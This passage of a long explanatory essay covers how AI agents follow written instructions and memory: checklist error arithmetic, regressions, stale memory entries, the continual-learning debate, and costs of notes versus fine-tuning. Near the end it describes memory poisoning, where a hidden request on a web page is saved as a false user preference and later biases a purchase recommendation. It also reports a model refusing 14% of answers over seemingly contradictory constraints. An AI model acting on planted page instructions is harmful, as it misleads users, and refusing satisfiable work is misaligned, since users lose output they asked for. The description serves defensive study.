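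These figures are already out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports a rerun of the test, known as IFScale, with models from 2026. The tenfold improvement in the title cannot be in accuracy, which was already 68%, so it must be in something else, such as the error rate or the number of keywords a model can handle before it starts missing them. Arize sells software for monitoring AI applications, and its result needs independent confirmation, but a large improvement in a year would not be surprising.

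Including a keyword is also an unusually easy instruction to follow, because it takes little judgement and one keyword rarely interferes with another. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tests explicit constraints that must all hold together, each checked by a program, and describes the decline as a phase transition, meaning an abrupt change. Instructions for working agents are wordier, averaging 1,723 words and about 12 constraints in *AGENTIF* (2025), where models rarely followed the longest ones perfectly.

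The arithmetic of a long checklist is unforgiving. Suppose a checklist has 50 items and the agent follows each one 98% of the time. If the items are independent, so that missing one makes the agent neither more nor less likely to miss another, the probability of following all 50 is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

The agent misses one item per task on average, and only about 36% of its reports are free of mistakes. For 90% of its reports to be free of mistakes, it would have to follow each item about 99.8% of the time.

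Treating misses as independent is a simplification, because they can cluster or spread out. If the agent ignores the whole checklist in 2% of reports and follows all of it in the rest, each item has a 98% success rate and 98% of reports are perfect. If no two misses fall in the same report, fifty items with a 2% miss rate produce exactly one miss in every report, and no report is perfect. The true share of perfect reports could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, and a user can find it only by checking whole reports.

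Items also differ in difficulty. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on one instruction at a time. It always succeeded at adding a title or avoiding commas, but it met one type of character-count requirement only 62% of the time. If a checklist contains an item like that, the agent can complete the whole list at most 62% of the time, however well it does on the other items. The success rate for each item may also fall as the list grows, so a 98% rate measured on a short list is probably too optimistic for a long one.

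Long conversations can have a similar effect on a single instruction. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) introduced PrefEval, which has 3,000 pairs of a user's preference and a later question to which it applies. Without a reminder, the model had to notice for itself that the preference applied, and after ten turns of conversation it followed the preference less than 10% of the time. Those ten turns came to about 3,000 tokens, which fit easily in a modern context window, so lack of space was not the cause. The result is from early 2025, and current models may do much better.

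The obvious remedy is to delete instructions for things the model would do anyway. *AGENTIF* recommends splitting a task into smaller ones with fewer instructions each. For the sales report, the agent could calculate the totals with one set of rules and format the page with another. A user can also repeat the most important rule in the request.

The agent could also check the finished report against the list, a few items at a time. If this corrected half of the misses, the agent would satisfy each item 99% of the time, and the share of perfect reports would rise from 36% to about 60%, again assuming independence. Checking takes more time and text, but the agent no longer has to keep 50 rules in mind while it writes.

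### Instructions that conflict

Adding a rule can break something that used to work, which programmers call a regression. *RECAP* (Deshpande, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) tests for regressions in instructions. Each run has 15 or 20 steps, and each step adds, changes or deletes one constraint on the model's writing. For example, a step might raise a 200-word limit to 500 or delete a rule about tone. After every step, the researchers check the model's answers against all the current constraints. They also check them against the old versions, to see whether the model starts following a deleted rule again.

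The simplest method in the comparison includes the current list of constraints in each request and keeps no other memory. The other methods also adapt the prompt or build up notes as the constraints change. They receive only the latest change, get no feedback from the test, and must practise on tasks they generate themselves. In the table, forgetting is the largest drop in a constraint type's success rate from its earlier best.

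| Method | Constraints met, Llama 3.3 70B | Constraints met, GPT-OSS-120B | Forgetting, GPT-OSS-120B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current list only | 59.5% | 63.0% | 17.9 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 60.0% | 61.0% | 22.4 |
| GEPA | 60.3% | 50.6% | 26.8 |
| ACE | 60.2% | 45.4% | 33.0 |

No method was significantly better than the plain list, and some did much worse with GPT-OSS-120B. Over 20 steps, ACE's notes grew to about 9,000 characters. The adaptive methods kept outdated values and sometimes invented rules, such as a limit on sentences when the constraint was about words. GPT-OSS-120B then saw contradictions and refused to write 14% of its answers. In one case with ten constraints, it replied that they could not all be satisfied, while every other method met five. (A refusal like this misses all ten items at once, so it is also an example of misses that are not independent.)

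MIPROv2 failed differently, settling on a prompt early and never revising it, and 31% of GPT-OSS-20B's answers followed outdated instructions. One answer began with "In addressing", a phrase left over from an earlier topic, although the current rule required the first word to be "To".

The comparison disadvantages ACE, which Zhang and colleagues designed to learn from the results of real attempts. When Deshpande and colleagues gave it all the current constraints during adaptation, its score rose from 45.4% to 61.4%. That was still slightly below the plain list's score, and ACE used 2.8 times as many tokens. All four models in the study were open models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones might handle cluttered notes better. Even so, if the user can state the current rules, a clean list of them may be enough.

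A user can run a simple regression test without special software. The London user could keep one past sales report for London and one for Tokyo, along with the correct version of each. After each change to the instructions, the agent writes both reports again and the user compares them with the correct versions. If a new rule for Tokyo has changed the London dates, the user will see the mistake before the next real report. These two examples will catch the conflicts that have already caused trouble, but not every mistake.

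Keeping separate notes for separate kinds of work prevents some conflicts. *RIZZ* (Goel, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sorts notes into branches. A model first labels each request with its task and subject. If an existing branch has the same task and a similar enough subject, the system uses it. Otherwise it starts a new one. The agent uses notes from the branch to answer the request, a program scores the answer, and the system saves it as an example only if the score is high enough.

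To compare two subjects, the system first checks whether their labels have nearly the same meaning. If not, it counts words:

overlap = number of shared words / number of different words in both labels

The labels "london-office" and "tokyo-office" share one of three distinct words, so their overlap is 0.33. This is below the 0.40 threshold for using the same branch, so the two offices would get separate branches unless the first check had already matched them. Separate branches isolate only notes about mistakes, because the system can still retrieve rules and successful examples from other branches.

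With Claude Haiku 4.5, the average score on TRACE, a varied series of tasks, rose from 63.7% without memory to 70.6%. Success on τ-Bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, rose from 35.2% to 40.0%. But separate branches account for only part of the gain. In a smaller test with GPT-4o mini, putting everything into one branch lowered the score by 2.0 points, while leaving out the saved lessons lowered it by 6.6.

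Dividing notes too finely can also be harmful. On DS-1000, a set of programming problems, the system split its notes across about 40 branches, most with fewer than ten examples, and did worse than with no memory. In several of these tests, the scoring program had the correct answers, which an ordinary user would not have. For most people, keeping a file for each client or type of report gives much of the benefit with a simpler setup.

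### Instructions that were right once

An outdated instruction is hard for the software to spot because it is still relevant to the request. A search for "London report dates" will find the old format as easily as the new one. Zhou and colleagues state when this makes memory worse than useless. Let ξ be the probability that the agent reads an outdated entry, η the probability that it then acts on it, and b the improvement in its success rate from entries that are still correct. Memory does more harm than good if

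ξη > b

If the agent reads an outdated entry in 60% of tasks and follows it half the time, it loses 30 percentage points. Correct entries that add 20 points would not make up for this.

In the main experiment, a simulated agent learned which tool worked for each type of task, and then the working tool changed. After the change, the agent succeeded in 21.0% of tasks with append-only memory, which only adds entries, and in 30.9% with no memory. A fixed program, not a language model, chose the tools, and its basic strategy without notes determined the 30.9%. The result shows that outdated entries can be worse than no memory, but the experiment did not measure how often this happens in a real assistant.

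The table gives success rates after the change. The tests include some with real files, some with invented user preferences, and the questions from MemoryAgentBench. The third method keeps only the latest value of each entry. TEPA, the researchers' own system, withdraws entries that new evidence contradicts.

| Test | What produced the answers | No memory | Append-only | Latest value only | TEPA |
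|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tools | A fixed program | 30.9% | 21.0% | 21.0% | 95.0% |
| Real files | A fixed program | 29.8% | 20.3% | 20.3% | 95.0% |
| User preferences | A fixed program | 83.7% | 13.8% | n/a | 87.2% |
| Changed facts | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | n/a | 58.3% | 89.0% | 89.0% |

Simple replacement failed with the tools because the experiment's software recorded a tool only when it succeeded. After the change, the program kept choosing the old tool and failing, so there was no new success to record and the old entry stayed in place. TEPA could withdraw the entry because it also counts failures.

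In the DeepSeek-v4-Flash test, where the new facts arrived directly, replacement did exactly as well as TEPA. Of the four tests, this one is most like a user correcting the agent. When the London user announces the new date format, the agent doesn't have to infer it from repeated failures, so overwriting the old line should be enough. In the preference test, TEPA did no better over the whole test than having no memory, so it prevented harm without adding a benefit.

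TEPA scores each entry with the same formula as Zhu and colleagues' system, counting each confirmation as a success and each contradiction as a failure. It withdraws an entry if the score falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. This rule alone would be far too slow to remove a well-established entry, since one with 20 confirmations would need 49 contradictions to fall below 0.3. TEPA therefore also withdraws an entry if its recent success rate is below 34%, based on at least three outcomes, so two failures in the last three outcomes are enough. It archives withdrawn entries and can restore them if the old value becomes correct again.

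To replace or withdraw an entry, an agent must know which old entry the new evidence contradicts. TEPA gives each entry a key identifying its subject, and treats entries with the same key but different values as conflicting. In the experiments, fixed rules assigned the keys. When Zhou and colleagues made 20% of the keys wrong, TEPA's success in the simulation fell from 95.0% to 77.7%. In an ordinary assistant, the model would probably have to choose the key. If it filed the Tokyo format under "date format", the new rule would replace the one for London, whereas filing it under "date format, Tokyo" would keep both rules.

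Some instructions need an expiry date more than a replacement. "Send the draft to Priya while Tom is on leave" should end when Tom comes back, and the agent can save his return date with the instruction. A preference for high floors has no natural end, and deleting it after a year would bring back a problem the user had already solved. A review date is better for entries like that. On that date, the agent asks whether the preference still holds and keeps it unless the user objects.

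Rules in code can also go out of date. If the London office starts writing months as words, a script that prints dates in the form 05/06/2026 will keep using that format in every report until somebody changes the script.

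## What can written instructions not capture, and when do weight updates do better?

An outdated date rule is easy to fix once somebody notices it, because one line of text or code holds everything the agent needs. AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel thinks people could never pass on much of what they learn at work this way. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) calls this problem a huge bottleneck to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any job a person can.

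### Patel's saxophone students

Patel had spent over 100 hours using language models to build tools for his podcast. They tidied automatic transcripts, picked clips to post and drafted essays with him, and he rated them five out of ten. It bothered him more that they stayed at that level. He could keep changing the system prompt, but the tools never improved the way a new employee would.

Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone through written instructions. A student makes one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes detailed instructions about what went wrong. The next student reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker. When he fails too, the teacher improves the instructions for the student after him. Patel is sure that nobody would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became. A child learns by blowing, listening and adjusting, but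 each of these students is holding the instrument for the first time, much as a model starts every session with the same weights.

His human editors, by contrast, became extremely good without a training programme for each part of the job. They noticed small things for themselves, thought about what excited him and what the audience liked, and changed how they worked. Nobody had to turn what they learned into written instructions, and it may not have been possible to do so.

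Patel agrees that models learn within a session. When a model drafts an essay with him, its first few paragraphs are bad, but after he rewrites one and shows the model his version, its next suggestions are good. By the end of the session, that understanding is gone. A summary can preserve some of it, but he expects summaries to be brittle outside programming. Even in programming, Claude Code often reversed improvements he and the model had worked hard on, because the summary of the conversation left out the reasons for the changes.

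### Byrnes on notes and new concepts

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes keeping track of information from acquiring new concepts, and he thinks a model's concepts have to be in its weights. In his thought experiment, developers train a model on data with all linear algebra removed, then put linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer tricky questions that go beyond the books, or build on the subject.

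Byrnes's reason is based on the limits of the forward pass, the single run through the model's layers that produces each token. A sentence about eigenvectors makes sense only to a reader who already understands matrix multiplication, which in turn depends on simpler ideas. The model has to work through that whole chain in a fixed number of layers, then start again with the same weights for the next token. It can write notes, but Byrnes regards them as extra pages in a textbook it doesn't understand. A human student changes as she reads, so after a few weeks she easily understands a sentence that once meant nothing to her. If she could send her notes back in time to her earlier self, they wouldn't help much, because she would still need those weeks of study.

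Critics answer that a model can get around the limit on layers by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back. It could explain a matrix to itself in terms that its early layers handle well, and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, could make it better at writing such explanations. Byrnes replies that no explanation could make so many ideas that build on one another clear in one pass. Nobody has run the experiment, so both claims are still predictions.

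Even if Byrnes is right, his argument doesn't apply to most office rules. An instruction about dates, for example, uses concepts that every current model has. The argument matters for a new field of science, or for a large private program whose parts depend on one another in ways not found in public code. Byrnes thinks models already tend to fail in that kind of program.

### Four replies

In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, Nathan Lambert (2025) objects to the comparison with people. He expects language-model systems to learn continually, but not like humans, and compares the industry to aircraft makers, who stopped trying to build a bird and went on to build the 737. He thinks larger models with more context will end up indistinguishable from a human learner in practice. His evidence is that models already pick up subtle context very quickly and that ChatGPT's memory had become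 much better for him. He expected the results to start looking magical within 18 months, or by early 2027. Lambert doesn't say how a longer context would supply what the saxophone student lacks, but he claims that most useful work won't need it.

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), who writes a newsletter on AI, doubts that Patel has tried hard enough. He points out that a teacher of language models has options the saxophone teacher lacks. The teacher can write notes millions of tokens long, write programs for the student, and return the student to exactly the same state as often as necessary. For the essays, Mowshowitz suggests loading curated examples of Patel's style at the start. For the lost improvement in the code, he would explain the reason in a comment beside it, as human programmers do, so that Claude reads the comment whenever it considers a change.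 He admits he doesn't know whether this works yet. He also notes that employers spend years training some employees, while hardly anyone has put comparable effort into one AI tool.

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, commenting on the essay at the Dwarkesh Podcast, agreed with much of it but disagreed about weight updates, which Patel had dismissed as nothing like human learning. Greenblatt guesses that people at work mostly notice when something went well or badly and then adjust, and that reinforcement learning could do the same from a colleague's feedback or the model's own judgement. Current models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each attempt. He considers these differences of degree, and both are shrinking. He thinks simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would be enough for Patel's podcast tasks, but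 no company had made this easy to use.

Greenblatt also thinks that something other than learning on the job limits AI on most useful tasks. His example, from June 2025, was programming, where models could not yet match a person given three hours, usually because they got confused or were poor at acting as agents. Models have long since passed that mark even though their weights stayed fixed during use, which supports his point.

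*Continual Learning in Token Space* (Letta, 2025) makes the most developed case for text. Letta sells software for agents with long-term memory, so it has an interest in the answer. It describes an agent as a combination of model weights and learned context. Researchers have spent decades trying to update weights without damaging old abilities, and Letta proposes updating the context instead. People can read the context, restore an earlier version, or move it to a new model, whereas anything learned in the weights stays behind when the user switches models. Letta concedes that simply adding to the context until it overflows, then summarising it, is a poor substitute for learning. It wants agents to reorganise their notes between sessions and eventually move some of them into the weights.

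### The argument in 2026

Patel later put more weight on skills specific to one workplace, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. A biologist had told him that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily learn this from labelled images. Patel accepts that, but thinks it would not be worth building a separate training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for the next small task. He predicted that an AI company would release something called continual learning in 2026, and that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

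In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel still thinks that even an endless line of saxophone students could not together write notes that would let the next one play proficiently at the first attempt. He offers no new evidence for this, and most of the essay is about what would follow if models did learn continually.

Others have become more optimistic about text. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, suggested in a comment under the December essay that notes in a file system might amount to continual learning once models get good enough at using them. Letta's *towards agents that learn* claims that each new generation of models uses its context better than the last, but still describes the methods for writing such memories as rudimentary. Byrnes is not persuaded by how much more work models can do in 2026, because he thinks a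 person who had read billions of lines of code could complete eight-hour programming tasks by combining what they already knew, without learning anything.

Over the past year, models with fixed weights have become much more useful than Patel seemed to expect of models that can't learn on the job. But completing harder tasks within one session doesn't show that an agent gets better at a job over six months, as in his example of an AI video editor. He gave a 50% chance of that happening by 2032.

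### Four separate claims

"Notes are not enough" covers at least four claims that call for different remedies, though people on both sides tend to treat them as one.

| Claim | Example | Would changing the weights help? |
|---|---|---|
| No words convey the skill | Breath control on a saxophone | Yes, given practice and feedback |
| Words convey it, but the model cannot act on them | A textbook on an unfamiliar branch of mathematics | Yes, if training produces the missing concepts |
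| The model can act on each lesson, but too many depend on one another | The reasons behind hundreds of design choices in one program | Probably, though it may disturb other abilities |
| The agent never notices the lesson | An audience loses interest during long introductions | Only if something else supplies the feedback |

**Some skills can't be put into words.** The saxophone is a persuasive example because playing it involves muscles, which a language model doesn't have. Patel's own experience suggests that editing a transcript is different, because the model improved as soon as it had read a paragraph in his style. He could save that paragraph with a dozen others and load them all next time. In Hassell and colleagues' tests of taste in films and games, GPT-5 predicted people's choices almost as well from examples alone as from examples with written critiques. Users may therefore be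 able to convey a preference through examples even when they can't state it as a rule. This evidence doesn't cover skills that need repeated practice with correction, and no experiment has compared six months of saved examples with six months of human experience.

**The model cannot act on the words.** On one SkillsBench task, every attempt failed without skill files and most succeeded with them, so text can sometimes turn failure into success. But those files relied on concepts the model already had, and some skills came with working programs. Byrnes's claim is about concepts the model lacks, and the only evidence for it so far is theoretical.

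**Too many lessons depend on one another.** Some evidence supports this. In Zhou and colleagues' memory tests, DeepSeek-v4-Flash nearly always failed when a question combined several stored facts, though this was partly because the software used a simple word search. On *Continual Learning Bench*, a test of whether agents improve from one task to the next, keeping earlier work in the context window still beats more elaborate memory systems, according to Snorkel AI, which sells data and tools for AI development. One explanation is that a memory system breaks experience into separate entries and loses the connections between them. That would also fit Patel's summary, which kept the code improvement but dropped the reason for it.

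**The agent never notices the lesson.** This may account for most of the difference between Patel's tools and his editors. After one or two tasks in a program, a person roughly knows how its parts fit together and stops exploring. In the account of the benchmark from Snorkel AI, coding agents explore the same code again in every session. The structure of a program is easy to put into words, and the agents had the information and the means to write it down. Letta reports that even the best models don't naturally edit their system prompts as they learn. In a June 2026 audit, Letta concluded that models still act as if they were temporary and that prompting alone could not fix this. If that's right, developers may have to change the weights to get agents that keep better notes.

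If nobody notices a lesson, it will be missing from both the notes and the training data, so fine-tuning would not teach an agent with this problem much more than notes would. Greenblatt's point about self-judgement applies to notes as much as to weights.

### What a prefix can and cannot do

Whether a model can act on written instructions can also be studied mathematically, by asking which behaviours an input can produce in a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, if its weights never change. Researchers usually study this with a prefix or soft prompt, a set of numerical vectors placed before the input. Training can adjust these vectors freely, whereas text can only use the fixed vectors of real tokens. Li and Liang, who introduced the method in *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), therefore ranked text prompts below tuned prefixes in expressive power. Any limit on what a prefix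 can do also applies to text of the same length.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, found a limit in the attention mechanism, which lets a transformer combine information from different tokens. For each token i, an attention head gives every token j in the input a score sᵢⱼ and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

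The head's output is the weighted average tᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is what token j contributes. Now add a prefix of one vector, whose own contribution is v₀. It takes a share αᵢ of the attention. Its score adds a term to the bottom of the fraction and leaves the top unchanged, so every other weight shrinks by the same factor, to (1 − αᵢ)aᵢⱼ. The new output is

(1 − αᵢ)tᵢ + αᵢv₀

Suppose the head gives a weight of 0.6 to a date, 0.3 to a name and 0.1 to everything else. A prefix that takes half the attention reduces these to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The date still gets twice as much attention as the name. The prefix pushes the output toward v₀, but it can't make this head attend more to the name than to the date. Fine-tuning can, because it changes how the head calculates the scores.

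Petrov and colleagues concluded that a prefix can bring out skills a model already has but may fail to teach a skill that needs a new pattern of attention. In one experiment, a small transformer had learned to sort numbers in ascending order. Fine-tuning could make it sort in descending order, but no prefix they trained could.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, reach a related conclusion by treating the model as a Bayesian predictor. Training gives it a range of possible tasks, and the prompt is evidence about which one it faces. If the right task lies outside that range, some limits of prompting disappear only with a change of weights. Coins give a simple illustration. Take a model trained on coins whose chance of heads could be anything from 0% to 100%, all equally likely. After h heads and t tails, its best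 estimate for the next flip is

(h + 1) / (h + t + 2)

Suppose the real coin's chance of heads is either 20% or 80%. After ten heads in a row, the right estimate is 80%, but the model's estimate is 11/12, or about 92%. Putting example flips in the prompt changes the starting values of h and t, but the estimate still climbs towards 100% as the heads continue. The model could learn that only two kinds of coin exist by training on such coins, but not from any record of flips in its prompt. A large language model could learn this from a sentence about the two coins, because its training covers far more than coin flips, though nobody knows exactly how much it can learn this way.

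### Proofs that prompting is universal

Other proofs seem to show the opposite. Petrov and his co-authors later proved that a transformer with suitable weights can approximate any continuous function from one sequence to another, given the right prefix. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025) explains that one attention head is enough for this, but the number of layers must grow in proportion to the sequence length.

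Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, go further and dispense with training. They show that a single layer of attention with random weights can approximate any reasonably smooth function with the right soft prompt. Their construction imitates a classical statistical method, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator:

f(x) ≈ Σₖ K(x, xₖ)yₖ / Σₖ K(x, xₖ)

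Here xₖ is a sample input, yₖ is its correct output, and K measures how similar x and xₖ are. The prompt works as a table of samples, and the attention head returns an average of their outputs, giving more weight to samples whose inputs are more similar to x.

This is consistent with the earlier limit. One prefix vector can only shift the head's output in a single direction, but with thousands, each new input attends to a different mixture of them, so the shift can vary with the input in any way the table specifies. The prefix still can't change the head's relative attention among the input tokens, but that isn't necessary when the prefix contains the answers.

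The table of samples grows quickly with the number of input dimensions. Placing samples a tenth of the range apart takes ten samples for one dimension, 100 for two, and a million for six. A sales report depends on far more than six things, so its table would be larger still. Hsu and Lai find a trade-off between the length of the prompt, the size of the numbers in it and the width of the network.

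Some proofs also need a special network. One result in *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) uses an eight-layer transformer whose first layer contains a purpose-built function that no commercial model has. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) cites a proof that prompting with ordinary text is Turing-complete, meaning that a suitable transformer can carry out any computation if the prompt describes it. Byrnes accepts this but doesn't think it bears on learning, because a model could follow the steps of such a computation without understanding what it was for.

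The London user cannot tell from either set of theorems whether a page of notes will teach an agent to write like a colleague. The universality proofs show that a suitable input exists, sometimes for a transformer chosen to suit the proof, but not that anyone could find it, write it in English or fit it in a context window. The proven limits apply to single attention heads, small networks or simple predictors. They may not carry over to a large model, where a change in one layer's output alters what the next layer attends to, and where the skill a user wants is probably a combination of skills the model already has. An experiment with a current model and real lessons would answer the question better than another proof of either kind.

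### Learning from context and learning from training

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller controlled comparison in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They built datasets of information that a model could not have seen before, then gave it the same information either in its context window or through fine-tuning. They tested whether the model could draw conclusions that followed from the information but were not stated in it.

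Overall, the models generalised more flexibly from context than from fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on "Priya approves the London report" may learn to complete that sentence but still fail when asked who is responsible for approving reports in London, or which report Priya approves. The same model answers easily when the sentence is in its context. However, fine-tuned models could sometimes infer "B is A" from "A is B" if the statement belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge.

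In these results, text seems to work better than weight updates for a modest amount of information that fits in the context window. This casts some doubt on the assumption that putting a lesson in the weights makes a model understand it more deeply. The results don't test skills that improve with practice, such as those of Patel's editors, and weight updates may still work better for those.

#### How much data a lesson needs

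A user can state a rule once, and a model can follow it in the next sentence. Reinforcement learning usually gives the model a single number for each attempt. If that number only records success or failure, it carries at most one bit of information and doesn't identify what went wrong, such as an incorrect date or total, or the wrong tone. As Letta points out, an update to text can use a user's whole explanation.

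Models can also be trained on explanations. *Programming by Backprop* (2025) studies fine-tuning on written instructions, and according to its subtitle, one instruction is worth 100 examples. If a similar ratio held in general, training a model on a user's notes would be much more practical than training it on a user's corrected reports, of which the London office produces 52 a year.

Kokotajlo thinks running many copies of a model could make up for slow learning. In his comment on Patel's December essay, he imagines tens of thousands of copies collecting experience and sharing it. Even if they needed 1,000 times as much data as a person, together they could learn a new job faster than one person could. This works for jobs that many copies can do at once, but it doesn't help a model learn the preferences of one office.

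#### What an update damages

Catastrophic forgetting would matter less if a company could restore the weights it had before a bad update, but Letta points out that a modern model is too large to save in full after every small update.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, deals with part of this. It leaves the original weights W alone and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product the software adds to them:

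W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they contain about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many as W. A company can keep such an adapter for each customer and remove it if it causes problems. The temporary correction ΔW that Dherin and colleagues derived from a model's context also has this low-rank form, but it changes with every input, while an adapter stays the same until someone retrains it.

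Removing an adapter undoes any damage it did, but while it is in use, the model may be worse at something its owner never tested. Context collapse can do similar damage to written instructions, though the user can at least compare the old and new versions. Letta also lists questions that LoRA leaves open, such as where the feedback comes from and how much weight recent information should get relative to older knowledge.

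#### What it costs to carry notes

The model has to read its notes again for every response, and an agent may call the model dozens of times in one task. Suppose a provider charges $5 per million tokens of input and a tenth of that for text it has recently cached. Prices vary by model, and the costs below rise and fall in proportion. With 10,000 tokens of notes and 50 calls in a task, the first call costs 5 cents for the notes and the other 49 cost half a cent each:

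$0.05 + 49 × $0.005 = $0.295

An agent that completes 20 tasks a day, 250 days a year, would spend about $1,475 a year rereading its notes. If the notes grew to 500,000 tokens, the annual cost would be nearly $74,000. Rereading the London user's single 1,000-token page would cost about 3 cents per report, or $1.53 a year, which is too little for the savings to justify training a model.

Space can run out before money does. *Prosaic Continual Learning* works through a case with a context window of one million tokens. Each task needs 500,000 tokens and adds 1,000 tokens of new memories. At ten tasks a day, the memories take up the remaining space in

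500,000 / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

According to the essay, a better model should have come out by then, which can inherit the notes, compress them and carry on. Retrieval would also delay the limit, but it might miss something. Epoch AI's *the huge potential implications of long context inference* reports that context windows have been growing by a factor of 30 a year and describes very long ones as a possible route to continual learning. It cautions that hardware and algorithms will have to improve a lot before such windows can be used without unreasonable delay or expense.

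Personal weights avoid the rereading but can use hardware inefficiently. A provider keeps its chips busy by answering many people at once with the same weights. In his August 2026 essay, Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when it generates more than 2,400 responses at once. Someone with a private copy of the full weights who asks for one response at a time might use the hardware 100 times less efficiently. A large company could generate enough work to keep its own copy busy. Patel's estimate doesn't apply if the lessons fit in small adapters, because then many customers can share the main weights.

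### Cursor's retraining on user feedback

The completion model in Cursor, a code editor, is the best-known example of a deployed model whose weights keep changing. It suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts or ignores. Letta describes how Cursor continuously improves the model through reinforcement learning on this feedback, and calls it the one notable exception to models keeping the same weights after release.

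A made-up scoring rule shows what such training can teach. Say the model earns 3 points for a suggestion the programmer accepts, loses 1 for a suggestion the programmer ignores, and gets nothing if it makes no suggestion. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected score for making the suggestion is

3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1

This is above zero only when p is more than 25%. Over many suggestions, the model learns when to stay silent, though no programmer has explained when suggestions are annoying, and most probably couldn't. Patel's editors picked up the same sort of tacit knowledge, and weight updates seem to have an advantage over notes for lessons like this.

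Cursor's training on user feedback depends on unusually good conditions. Each suggestion is short, and a great many programmers respond within seconds. By contrast, the London user gives feedback once a week on a document with hundreds of details. Cursor's model also learns what suits its users as a group. If half of all offices wanted the day first in dates and half wanted the month first, training on everyone's corrections would not teach the model which format to use in London. The context would still have to include the report's destination.

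Some companies want to train models for individual organisations. In *Memory and Continual Learning*, an interview published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, the founders of the start-up Engram describe a future in which everyone has their own model that is always training. They want a model to know a company's private documents as well as it knows the capital of France. Lampinen and colleagues' results suggest that this is hard because a private document may state a fact only once, whereas ordinary training data gives the capital of France in many different sentences.

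### Collecting notes first and training on them later

The two methods can also work in sequence. An agent keeps new lessons as text, where the user can check and change them, and a later training run moves the well-tested ones into the weights. In the notation used for written memory, training looks for new weights θ′ such that

π(a | s; θ′) ≈ π(a | s, m; θ)

The new model should act without the notes m as the old model acts with them. For the London report, the process could go like this:

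1. The software invents a few hundred requests for reports, some for London and some for other offices.
2. The old model answers them with the notes in its context, so the London reports have the day first.
3. A person or a program checks the answers and discards the bad ones.
4. Training adjusts the weights, or an adapter, until the model gives the same answers without the notes.

Without the reports for other offices, the model might learn to put the day first everywhere. Letta proposes this kind of process and also suggests turning notes into marking criteria for reinforcement learning. Because the notes are kept as text, the company can repeat the training when it moves to a new model.

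Lampinen and colleagues found a way to make such training generalise better. They had a model read the information in its context and write down what followed from it, then added those conclusions to the training data. From the sentence about Priya, it might write "The London report needs Priya's approval" and "Ask Priya before sending the London report." Fine-tuning on the larger set improved results on several parts of their own tests and on other benchmarks. The method relies on models being better at drawing conclusions from information in their context than from information they were fine-tuned on.

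*Learning, Fast and Slow*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), updates a model's context and its parameters at the same time. It treats the context as "fast" weights, which absorb the details of a task from written feedback, and the parameters as "slow" weights, which change less. On reasoning tasks, the method needed as little as a third of the data that reinforcement learning alone needed, and it reached higher scores. The model also stayed closer to the original, with up to 70% less KL divergence, a measure of how much two models differ in the probabilities they give to the same outputs. After one task, the model was better at learning the next than a model trained only through its weights.

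At the same conference, Chan suggested in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* that context might protect old abilities because training can make more targeted changes to a model's weights when the model can tell from its context which task it is doing. So the notes may be useful during training as well as before it.

These results come from research tasks, none of which follows one user for months. Copying the effect of notes into the weights is also limited, because in the four steps above the old model supplies the answers, so the new one learns only what the old one could already do with the notes. The new model no longer has to read the notes, which frees space in the context window, but it still lacks practice, like the saxophone student. To get that practice, it would have to attempt tasks and learn from the results, as Greenblatt proposes, and it would need a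 reliable way to judge them.

Training also makes some lessons harder to change. If the London office later decides to write months as words, the user can't delete the old rule from the weights. A new line in the file would have to override it in every task until the next training run. Training therefore best suits stable lessons that come up in nearly every task, while lessons that may soon change are better left as text.

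## How can outsiders exploit or extract what an agent remembers?

Suppose the London user asks the agent to summarise a blog post from a company that sells accounting software. The page contains a hidden request to remember this company as the user's preferred supplier, and the agent may save that request as a note. Four months later, the user asks which accounting software to buy, and the agent recommends the company. By then the blog post is no longer in the context window, and the note looks like any other preference the user has expressed. Without memory, the request might have biased one summary, but its effect would have ended with the session.

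A prompt injection is outside content that a model mistakes for an instruction. When it gets into an agent's written memory, the result is memory poisoning, in which someone other than the user plants false or harmful content. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) points out that an attack on an agent without memory affects only one request, while a false statement the agent has saved returns in every later session that matches it. Saving the text also gives it more authority. An agent has some reason to distrust a web page, but the software presents memories as facts about the user, whose wishes the agent is supposed to follow.

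### Five stages at which memory can go wrong

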